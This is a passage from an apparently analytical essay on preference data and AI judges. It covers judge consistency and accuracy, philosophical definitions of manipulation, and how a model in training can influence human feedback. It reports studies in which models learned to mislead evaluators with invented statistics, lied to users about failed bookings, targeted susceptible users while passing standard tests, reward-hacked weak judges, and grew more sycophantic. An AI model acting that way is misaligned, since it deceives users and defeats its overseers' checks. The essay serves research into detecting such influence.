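Some of this relationship follows from logic. If a judge's verdicts on a pair conflict when the order changes, at least one is wrong. The judge's error rate is therefore at least half its pair instability, or 12.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard items. The models also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model should be both more consistent and more accurate. A strong correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean consistency can identify the more accurate of two leading models.

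Measuring a judge's consistency gives a minimum for its error rate but no maximum. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have a pair instability of zero, and rewording the question would never change its choice. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that human annotators had chosen the longer response in about 70 per cent of the comparisons they drew on, so this judge would agree with people most of the time and might look fairly accurate without considering the content.

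JudgeSense shows that an AI judge can be very consistent without being very accurate. Claude Sonnet repeated its coherence rating 99 per cent of the time, but gave the same rating as human experts only 45 per cent of the time. That rate of agreement with experts was the highest of the 25 judges, and a judge that rated every summary 4 out of 5 would have scored 35 per cent. Many of the mismatches may be only a point apart.

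"Accuracy" in these comparisons also often means agreement with people. JudgeSense uses the majority vote of human annotators as the correct answer in its preference task. If an AI had influenced those annotators, a judge that reproduced their influenced choices would count as accurate. High consistency and high measured accuracy, even together, would not show that the labels were free of influence.

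### Accuracy of single verdicts

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models can help a developer choose an AI judge. It doesn't show whether a given judge's more consistent verdicts are more often right, which someone deciding whether to trust a single label needs to know.

Making a judge more repeatable does not necessarily make it less dependent on framing. Suppose one judge picks the cautious answer half the time under any wording, while another always picks it under half the wordings and never under the rest. Repeating the same prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness but not the second judge's dependence on wording.

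Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show that a developer can shift a real judge from the random kind towards the wording-dependent kind by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. They gave Qwen3.6-27B (2026) 40 comparisons under 48 wordings, in both orders, with repeats. They then divided up the probability that two judgments of the same comparison would disagree if the wording and order varied at random:

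| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between identical requests | 35.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Wording | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Order | 5.5 points | 17.8 points |

Particular combinations of wording and order account for the rest. The figures for wording allow for retest noise, which would otherwise have hidden the increase. Gemma 4 31B (2026) also became more repeatable and more dependent on wording, though the changes were smaller.

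To see why this can happen, suppose one wording gives the cautious answer a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 40 per cent. With no randomness, the judge always gives the likelier verdict, so this modest difference makes it pick the cautious answer every time under the first wording and never under the second.

This also raises a doubt about SAGE. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that pair instability barely changed with temperature, and took this as a sign that sampling randomness wasn't driving their scores. But pair instability could stay level if order effects grew as randomness shrank.

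To relate steadiness to accuracy, Feng, Meng and colleagues collected votes in groups of four, using two wordings in both orders. They split the error of these votes into two parts:

average squared error = scatter of the votes around the judge's average + squared distance from that average to the right answer

A judge that always gives the same wrong answer has no scatter but a large distance from the right answer. At temperature 0, Qwen's scatter fell from 0.096 to 0.029 and its total error fell from 0.485 to 0.341, so its average verdict also moved closer to the right answer. Gemma's scatter fell too, but its total error hardly changed.

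A smaller total error can still come with fewer correct decisions. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 60 per cent of the time in either order, and a developer collects two votes in each order and accepts an answer only if it wins at least three of the four. The right answer wins 47.5 per cent of the time. If the judge instead always picks the right answer when it comes first but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second, its average is still 60 per cent, and the scatter falls by two-thirds, from 0.12 to 0.04. But the right answer wins only 36 per cent of the time, because many more comparisons end in a two-two tie.

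Qwen's actual votes showed a similar problem. Lowering the temperature raised the share of two-two ties from 19 to 39 per cent. Accuracy fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points if ties counted as no decision, but rose by an estimated 8 points if a coin toss settled them. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. In 905 of the 929 ties across five sets of votes at temperature 0, Qwen picked the answer shown first in all four votes. Swapping the order of the answers can therefore identify verdicts that give almost no information about which answer is better, even when repeating the identical test always produces the same verdict.

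There is some evidence that individual verdicts are more trustworthy when they stay the same after rewording. On three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues compared the average score across five wordings with the majority score, the one that more than half of the wordings produced. The correlation with human scores was 0.54 to 0.55 for the average and 0.55 to 0.63 for the majority score. The majority method appears to leave out items with no majority, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from dropping contested items. The intervals overlap, and some of the benefit might come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording.

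By contrast, wording hardly affected how well a judge's scores matched human scores across a whole dataset. The correlations for the default wording and the best one differed by at most 0.02. A judge can therefore appear equally accurate under two wordings while giving different scores to many of the same answers.

Individual verdicts from a panel of judges still need checking, because the judges may share a bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk of error in each panel verdict without using the correct answers. Its risk score combines how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others would predict, and how much the verdict changes with the order or the marking criteria. On Chatbot Arena, where people had compared chatbots' answers, a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human choice on 34 per cent of all items and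 on 19.5 per cent of the half with the lowest risk scores.

In one case, the whole panel chose the same answer and the human chose the other. Agreement alone would have made this verdict look safe, but it was extremely sensitive to a change of order, and Ba and colleagues' score marked it for review. The results don't show how much the sensitivity check contributes in general. A simpler score based only on the panel's uncertainty reduced the disagreement on Chatbot Arena to 23 per cent. The combined score also outperformed the alternatives on two datasets where it included no sensitivity measure, because the researchers had no changed versions.

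These results support using instability to choose which labels a person should recheck, but not treating stability as proof that a label is correct. The figures may be out of date for the leading models of late 2026, since none of these studies tested them and the most recent judges in JudgeSense were among the most consistent on comparisons.

### Lessons for human annotators

AI judges in SAGE were about three times as unstable when the answers were close in quality, and people in the kidney study showed a similar pattern. A test for AI influence on human annotators should therefore give the exposed and unexposed groups the same items. Otherwise, a group that happened to get closer comparisons could look more influenced.

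Noise affects results from people in the same way. If Ruth often changes her answer when nothing else changes, a low excess flip rate for wording is weak evidence about whether wording affects her.

The flip rates measured in AI judges don't carry over to people like Ruth. A developer can set an AI judge's temperature and erase its memory between two showings of the same comparison, but can't do either with her. Researchers also can't trace her judgment from one component to the next to learn whether a change of format altered her evaluation or only how she expressed it.

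Bellibatlu and colleagues stopped counting models from the same company as independent evidence after an earlier version of their work drew a general conclusion from three similar judges. This suggests a similar precaution for human studies, since annotators who learned the job from the same guidelines, or who use the same assistant every day, may also share their mistakes. If Ruth and 20 colleagues all use one assistant and all prefer the direct answer, their agreement could be much weaker evidence than 21 independent opinions.

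## What separates a manipulated preference from a constructed one

Suppose Ruth picks the direct headache answer under one wording and the cautious answer under another. She may have constructed both preferences on the spot, or an AI may have manipulated her. To tell which happened, a tester needs a definition of manipulation, and there is no agreed one. A common definition, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The report contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, but notes that the two can be hard to separate.

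### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features:

- *Incentive*: the system can earn more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Intent*: the system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This doesn't imply that it has a mind.
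- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person would have been better off without the influence.

Incentive and intent are both difficult to use as criteria for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never learn to act on it, while an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a language model, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation.

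Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. An influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what people have to be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Annotators seldom know how an assistant was trained, so if not knowing that were enough, almost all AI influence would be covert. Asking annotators whether they noticed an influence may not help, because they may be wrong or may say yes to please the questioner.

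Judging harm requires deciding which changes are bad for a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason even when it fails to change their mind. It causes outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

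Manipulation matters for preference data when it changes the labels, which neither kind of harm quite captures. If an attempt to manipulate Ruth fails, her labels don't change. A successful attempt may not harm her, since she isn't the one with the headache, but it can still give the developer a bad label and a later user bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so counting those tactics wouldn't identify the affected labels.

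### Bypassing reason and trickery

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation between people treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026).

An influential version of the first account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits subliminal messages and framing effects, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. A broader version counts every influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

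The encyclopedia discusses whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by quoting a 90 per cent survival rate, rather than a 10 per cent death rate, to get them to agree to an operation. One defence is that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a packed underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival out of the door to make him miss a job interview. If this is right, the same words could be innocent from one surgeon and manipulative from another, even if the patient reacted to both in the same way.

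On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or to make them attend to the wrong things. The manipulator can do this with true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that nagging and peer pressure need not involve a trick, so some philosophers count pressure as a separate form of manipulation.

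Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the belief or emotion must be faulty by the manipulator's own standards or by objective ones. The objective version is easier to apply to an AI, because a tester can check whether a text is misleading without knowing what the system was trying to do.

A workable definition for preference data is that a manipulated preference is one changed by covert or misleading influence. This excludes open pressure, which annotators can at least report. It also allows a preference to be both manipulated and constructed. For example, if an assistant has covertly accustomed Ruth to brisk advice, she may think first of the merits of brevity when she constructs a preference between two new answers.

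### Preferences with and without the system

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence mathematically. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one state and bad according to another. Over H steps, the person follows a path

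ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1})

Write π for the way the AI behaves and π_noop for doing nothing. The AI influences the person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

That is, the paths the person might take, or their probabilities, differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rate the first theory −100, but seeing it makes him a believer who rates each later one 100. Over three steps his ratings add up to 100, so a system trained to maximise the total will convert him. Bob would originally have wanted the system never to show him any, but once converted he wants it to continue.

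Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, Bob might have hated his first piano lesson and loved the rest. The inequality therefore identifies influence but can't distinguish manipulation from teaching.

The direction of an assistant's influence also depends on what "doing nothing" means, and more than one meaning is reasonable. Suppose that, after a month with an assistant, 55 of 100 annotators prefer the cautious headache answer. If 70 would have preferred it without any chatbot, the assistant has moved people towards the direct answer. But if they would otherwise have used a rival chatbot, and only 50 would then have preferred the cautious answer, the assistant has moved people towards caution.

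The preferences people would have had without the system aren't necessarily better. Ruth might have picked up a false belief about headaches from a magazine. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to establish in practice, but still find it useful for theory.

They also propose a standard that avoids deciding which influences are legitimate. A system's behaviour is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This is cautious, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets it. The standard still requires a baseline, because it compares every behaviour with doing nothing.

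### Four annotators

Suppose Ruth and three colleagues all judge the headache comparison. Each may or may not give the same answer under every wording.

| Annotator | Source of the preference | Why it might stay the same | Why it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | She has long believed that a doctor should look at recurring headaches | Her reason applies under every wording | She misreads a clumsy instruction |
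| Owen | He decides on the spot | The list of urgent symptoms always catches his eye first | Different wordings bring different considerations to mind |
| Nadia | An assistant showed her accurate, relevant figures on how rarely such headaches are serious | She understood the figures and always takes them into account | She thinks of them only when a question mentions risk |
| Karl | An assistant showed him figures from a study it had invented | He believes the figures whatever the wording | He thinks of them only when a question mentions risk |

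Knowing whether someone's answer changes therefore doesn't tell us which of the four they resemble. To see why, it helps to write down what each would choose with and without the assistant, under two equivalent wordings. This is one possible pattern:

| Annotator | No assistant, wording 1 | No assistant, wording 2 | Assistant, wording 1 | Assistant, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
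| Owen | Cautious | Direct | Cautious | Direct |
| Nadia | Cautious | Cautious | Direct | Direct |
| Karl | Cautious | Cautious | Direct | Direct |

If all four have used the assistant, a framing check compares the last two columns. Owen fails the check even though the assistant had no effect on him, while Karl passes despite being misled by it.

To find influence, a tester has to keep the wording fixed and compare choices made with and without the assistant. That comparison would pick out Nadia and Karl. Nobody can both have used the assistant and not have used it, so the tester needs earlier judgments or similar people who haven't used it.

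Nadia and Karl have identical rows, so even a perfect comparison would not tell them apart. The assistant gave Nadia real figures and Karl invented ones, and only examining what it wrote would reveal this. Whether someone was manipulated depends on what caused their answers, and framing invariance describes only the pattern of those answers.

### The consistency principle

Economists have a similar problem when choices depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option. Write Y for a person's choice and Y* for the option they prefer, and let C equal 1 if they would choose the same way under every frame. The consistency principle is then

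if C = 1, then Y = Y*

In Goldin and Reck's example, 40 per cent of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that customers are assigned to the two policies at random, and that making an option the default never stops anyone from choosing it. So 40 per cent of customers would share their data under either policy, and 35 per cent would refuse under either. Of the 75 per cent who choose consistently, 53 per cent (40 out of 75) prefer to share.

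Suppose the order of the headache answers has the same effect, so that 65 per cent of annotators choose the direct answer when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. A misleading text then persuades 15 in every 100 annotators to switch from always choosing the cautious answer to always choosing the direct one. The shares choosing the direct answer rise to 80 and 55 per cent. The share of annotators who are consistent is still 75 per cent, but the estimated share of these who prefer the direct answer rises from 53 to 73 per cent. The method counts the effect of the text as a change in preference, and the annotators' consistency does not reveal the manipulation.

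Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the principle fails when a bias leads people to make the same mistake under every frame a researcher observes. For instance, some people take a small payment today over a larger one later, whichever is the default, even though by their own long-term standards they would rather wait. Changing the default can't reveal this bias, but moving both payments into the future could. Similarly, changing the wording can't reveal the effect of a text that an annotator remembers under every wording.

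The principle doesn't depend on where a preference came from. Goldin and Reck define a preference by how well each option serves a person's objectives, whatever those are. If Karl wants the best outcome for the user, his false belief leads him to the wrong answer every time, and the principle fails. But if the assistant had covertly made him care more about brevity than safety, his consistent choice of the direct answer would serve his new objective, and the principle would hold despite the manipulation.

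Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid making claims about hidden preferences. Their ranking is close to Salant and Rubinstein's. Roughly, it places x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule applies whatever process produced the choices, so by itself it would treat Karl's steady choices just like Ruth's.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, based on evidence other than the choices themselves. In one example, a person picks x after hearing the options described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, x is the better guide to what they want.

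In extreme cases, such as dementia, nearly all of a person's choices may be suspect, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose choices are not suspect. A developer could likewise replace Karl's labels with those of annotators who had not read the invented figures.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Suppose a developer knew everything Karl would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this still wouldn't determine what he wants. They treat behaviour, π, as the result of applying a planner, p, to a reward function, R:

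p(R) = π

The reward function represents what a person wants, and the planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

If Ruth always picks the cautious answer, her choices fit three descriptions. She may prefer the cautious answer and be good at getting what she wants, she may prefer the direct answer and be reliably bad at getting what she wants, or she may have no preference and be following a habit.

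Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the description. For example, someone who wants good advice and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants bad advice and always does the opposite of what would get it. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine may be even simpler than a realistic account of human biases. An explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so they argue this part of their case for reasonable languages rather than proving it for every language.

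They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone is being irrational. Most would agree that Karl's preference deserves less weight because it rests on an invented study. They might disagree with each other if the assistant had shown him only true figures, selected to favour the direct answer.

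Armstrong and Mindermann also use this framework to describe manipulation. An AI may be manipulating people or overriding their preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. This definition would count against the assistant if Karl cares about the user's health, but perhaps not if he now cares mainly about brevity. To apply it, a tester would already need to know what Karl wants, and Karl's behaviour can't establish that without further assumptions.

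### What the judgments are for

How much instability matters depends on why the developer wants the judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the *extension* role, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them at least 75 per cent of the time. If the developer has a settled view and Owen's answer changes with the wording, at least one of his answers must differ from that view, and the developer can overrule him. By this standard, it doesn't matter where his preference came from, and a misleading text would improve his labels if it happened to bring him closer to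 the developer's view.

In the *evidence* role, annotators help the developer find something out, which might be a fact, such as whether the direct answer leaves out an urgent symptom. Instability is then a measurement error, and averaging over several wordings may reduce it. Nadia's accurate figures may make her a better source of evidence, while Karl's invented ones make him a worse one, even if his answers are stable.

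The developer might instead want to know what the public prefers. If most people would also make up their minds on the spot, Owen represents them well, and removing him would make public opinion look more settled than it is. Nobody misled Nadia, but she has seen figures that most people haven't, so her judgment is no longer a good guide to theirs.

In the *authority* role, annotators act like a small legislature. Coyne argues that a random or representative group could have some right to decide how a system behaves, if the developer agrees to grant it. Their decisions would count because of who they are, so Owen would be as entitled as any voter to decide late. But if the wording determines how he votes, whoever writes the question has taken some of the group's power. Karl's vote is also open to challenge, even if it never changes and the developer agrees with it.

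Coyne finds that many instructions to annotators don't make the annotator's role clear. An annotator's answer could then change with the wording just because they understood the job differently.

The role also affects what a developer can do with the results of a framing check. Dropping annotators who fail the check is ordinary quality control under extension, but under authority it could take away the group's right to decide, because the people who remain would no longer be a random or representative sample of the public.

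## How a model can influence the feedback it is trained on

The argument for using framing checks to detect AI influence assumes that influence makes judgments depend on the wording, the order or the asker. Whether it does depends on how the influence works. A model in training can affect Ruth's labels by writing convincing wrong answers, adapting its answers to people who are easily swayed, suggesting which label to give, agreeing with what people already believe, or giving her a skewed set of answers to compare. It can do all of this without a plan, because training strengthens whatever scores well, for good reasons or bad. Some of these influences are neither covert nor misleading, so they wouldn't count as manipulating her preferences, but all of them can change what the next model learns.

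### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators reward answers that seem right to them. If a model can make its answers convincing more easily than it can make them correct, training may only make them more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

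| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators chose between two possible answers about each passage, so their error rate of 58.5 per cent was worse than guessing.

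Wen and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that before RLHF, it often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, and the evidence it invented was sometimes irrelevant. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

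Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, think faults in the training setup may explain much of this. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the passage. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how it sounded. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

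Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1 (2024), and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, without the reward hacking seen in the original setup, where the reward rose while true performance fell. When they withheld the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that a length limit had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

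The original study is still evidence that people misjudge answers trained to sound right, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also suggests that RLHF can produce them. It reports that RLHF made Llama 3 8B use more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and make more statements that are true but misleading.

The evidence is stronger for AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw each problem in full, and the researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of training. The reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. Adding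 a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer, but only once the researchers had limited the length of the critic's arguments, because without a limit the critic learned to win by writing more.

People can also go on trusting a source that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. When they didn't, the right adviser persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. The experiments show how people respond to a model told to persuade them, not what RLHF teaches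 a model, but they are relevant to preference data because annotators also seldom learn whether they were right.

Framing checks are unlikely to catch this kind of influence, though none of these studies tried them. If the direct headache answer cites an invented study, the citation stays in the answer when the tester rewords the instruction, swaps the order of the answers or names a different asker.

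An identical retest might detect the influence at an intermediate stage. Suppose Ruth would originally choose the cautious answer 88 per cent of the time, so she switches on 21 per cent of retests (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). As the direct answer becomes more persuasive, her chance of choosing the cautious one falls to 50 per cent, and she switches on half of retests. When that chance falls to 12 per cent, she again switches on 21 per cent of retests, although she now usually picks the wrong answer.

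The maths experiment supports this reasoning. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each solution and used the average as the reward. Averaging removed much of the judge's randomness, but the model still learned to exploit errors that the votes had in common.

### Answers adapted to susceptible people

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. The chatbot, Llama 3 8B, behaved well in nearly all cases at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging those who wanted to steal or take drugs, because the simulated users rewarded it for this.

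The researchers then assumed that only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were just 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but the booking chatbot, prevented from lying, learned to talk users out of booking instead.

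The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. Real users may be harder to recognise or less predictable in what they reward. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give this sort of feedback, which seems plausible.

Ruth, an annotator, is harder for a model to target than a user is. She usually rates answers that the model wrote without knowing anything about her, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some did for Anthropic's early data. PRISM's annotators did too.

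A check that averages over all annotators would probably miss a model's targeting of a few. If 2 per cent of annotators had an excess flip rate of 30 percentage points and the rest had none, the average would be 0.6 points. Of the four checks, changing the asker seems the most likely to change the targeted people's ratings. Someone who depends on a chatbot might rate its answer generously when the chatbot asks, and less generously when a hospital asks. But someone who likes the answer because it approves of what they already wanted to do should like it whoever asks. Rewording the question or swapping the answers should make little difference to either person. These predictions are also untested.

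### Suggested labels

To save time, developers can show annotators an AI's label and ask them to correct it if necessary. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people do this. Each of 2,784 participants checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors.

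Beck and colleagues randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate participants could earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

| Error in the suggested figure | How often people corrected it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
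| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke a rule about what to count | 31% |

People who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68 versus 66 per cent). Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a clear effect.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the participants may explain the result.

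Every participant saw suggestions from an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. People might have misapplied the counting rules without them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared how people labelled text with and without suggestions from GPT-4. Five people labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and Covid vaccination. Without suggestions, 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen were also applied by a majority of the five. With suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI therefore changed the figure by a few percentage points at most.

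The suggestions also changed the labelling results. The number of excerpts assigned to the theme of basing vaccination decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4 appeared much more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most importantly for a framing check, the suggestions made people more consistent with each other. All five annotators applied 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and 38 per cent when the labels were highlighted on the screen. A suggestion could also make one person more consistent across retests. Suppose Ruth normally switches her answer on 42 per cent of retests. If a highlighted suggestion determines her choice both times in 60 of every 100 comparisons, she can switch only on the other 40. If she switches on those at her usual rate, her overall flip rate falls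 to about 17 per cent.

If the suggestion stays on the screen, an identical retest or a reworded question may make the influenced labels look better than uninfluenced ones. Swapping the order of the answers should reveal the influence only if the highlight stays in the same position while the answers move. Changing the asker might matter if it also changes who seems to have made the suggestion. Beck and colleagues' survey results make this plausible, but mentioning AI had a small effect in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, which is evidence against it. Removing the suggestion would be more informative than any of these four checks, unless Ruth remembers it.

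### Agreement with the user or annotator

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also describes how Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

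Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can enlarge a bias like this. They start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

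Suppose the user with the headache adds, "I'm sure I'm just dehydrated", and is wrong. Before training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. Annotators prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them 62 per cent of the time, which gives agreeing answers a lead of 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry model. Training raises the rate of agreement to 52 per cent with β = 1 and to 83 per cent with β = 4, although the annotators are equally biased in both cases.

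When β is small, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

where p is the old rate of agreement. If p is close to zero, the model almost never agrees with the false belief, and there is little for training to amplify.

Annotators can choose agreeing answers over correcting ones more than half the time without giving them a higher average score. Shapira and colleagues show that which kind of answer scores higher on average depends on the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Suppose annotators compare ten agreeing answers with the same correcting answer. Nine of the ten win 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which is dangerous, wins 1 per cent of the time. The agreeing answers win 54 per cent of the time overall,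 but their average log-odds is −0.09, so they score lower on average than the correcting answer.

To look for this bias in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the others, where the scores favoured correction.

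Annotators might prefer answers that agree with the user because they find agreement kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared beliefs matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers.

Changing who seems to be asking could help show whether Ruth chooses the agreeing answer out of kindness or because she shares the user's belief that dehydration causes the headaches. If she is being kind, she may choose the agreeing answer for the user but the correcting one for a hospital. If she shares the belief, she should choose the agreeing answer for both. Rewording the question might change her choice if it makes her think about accuracy, but swapping the order of the answers or repeating the question shouldn't systematically weaken either motive. These predictions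 come from reasoning, without direct evidence.

A more direct test would be to remove "I'm sure I'm just dehydrated" from the user's message and see whether Ruth still preferred the same answer. However, this changes more than the framing, because a good reply to someone with a false belief may need to address that belief.

### A skewed set of answers

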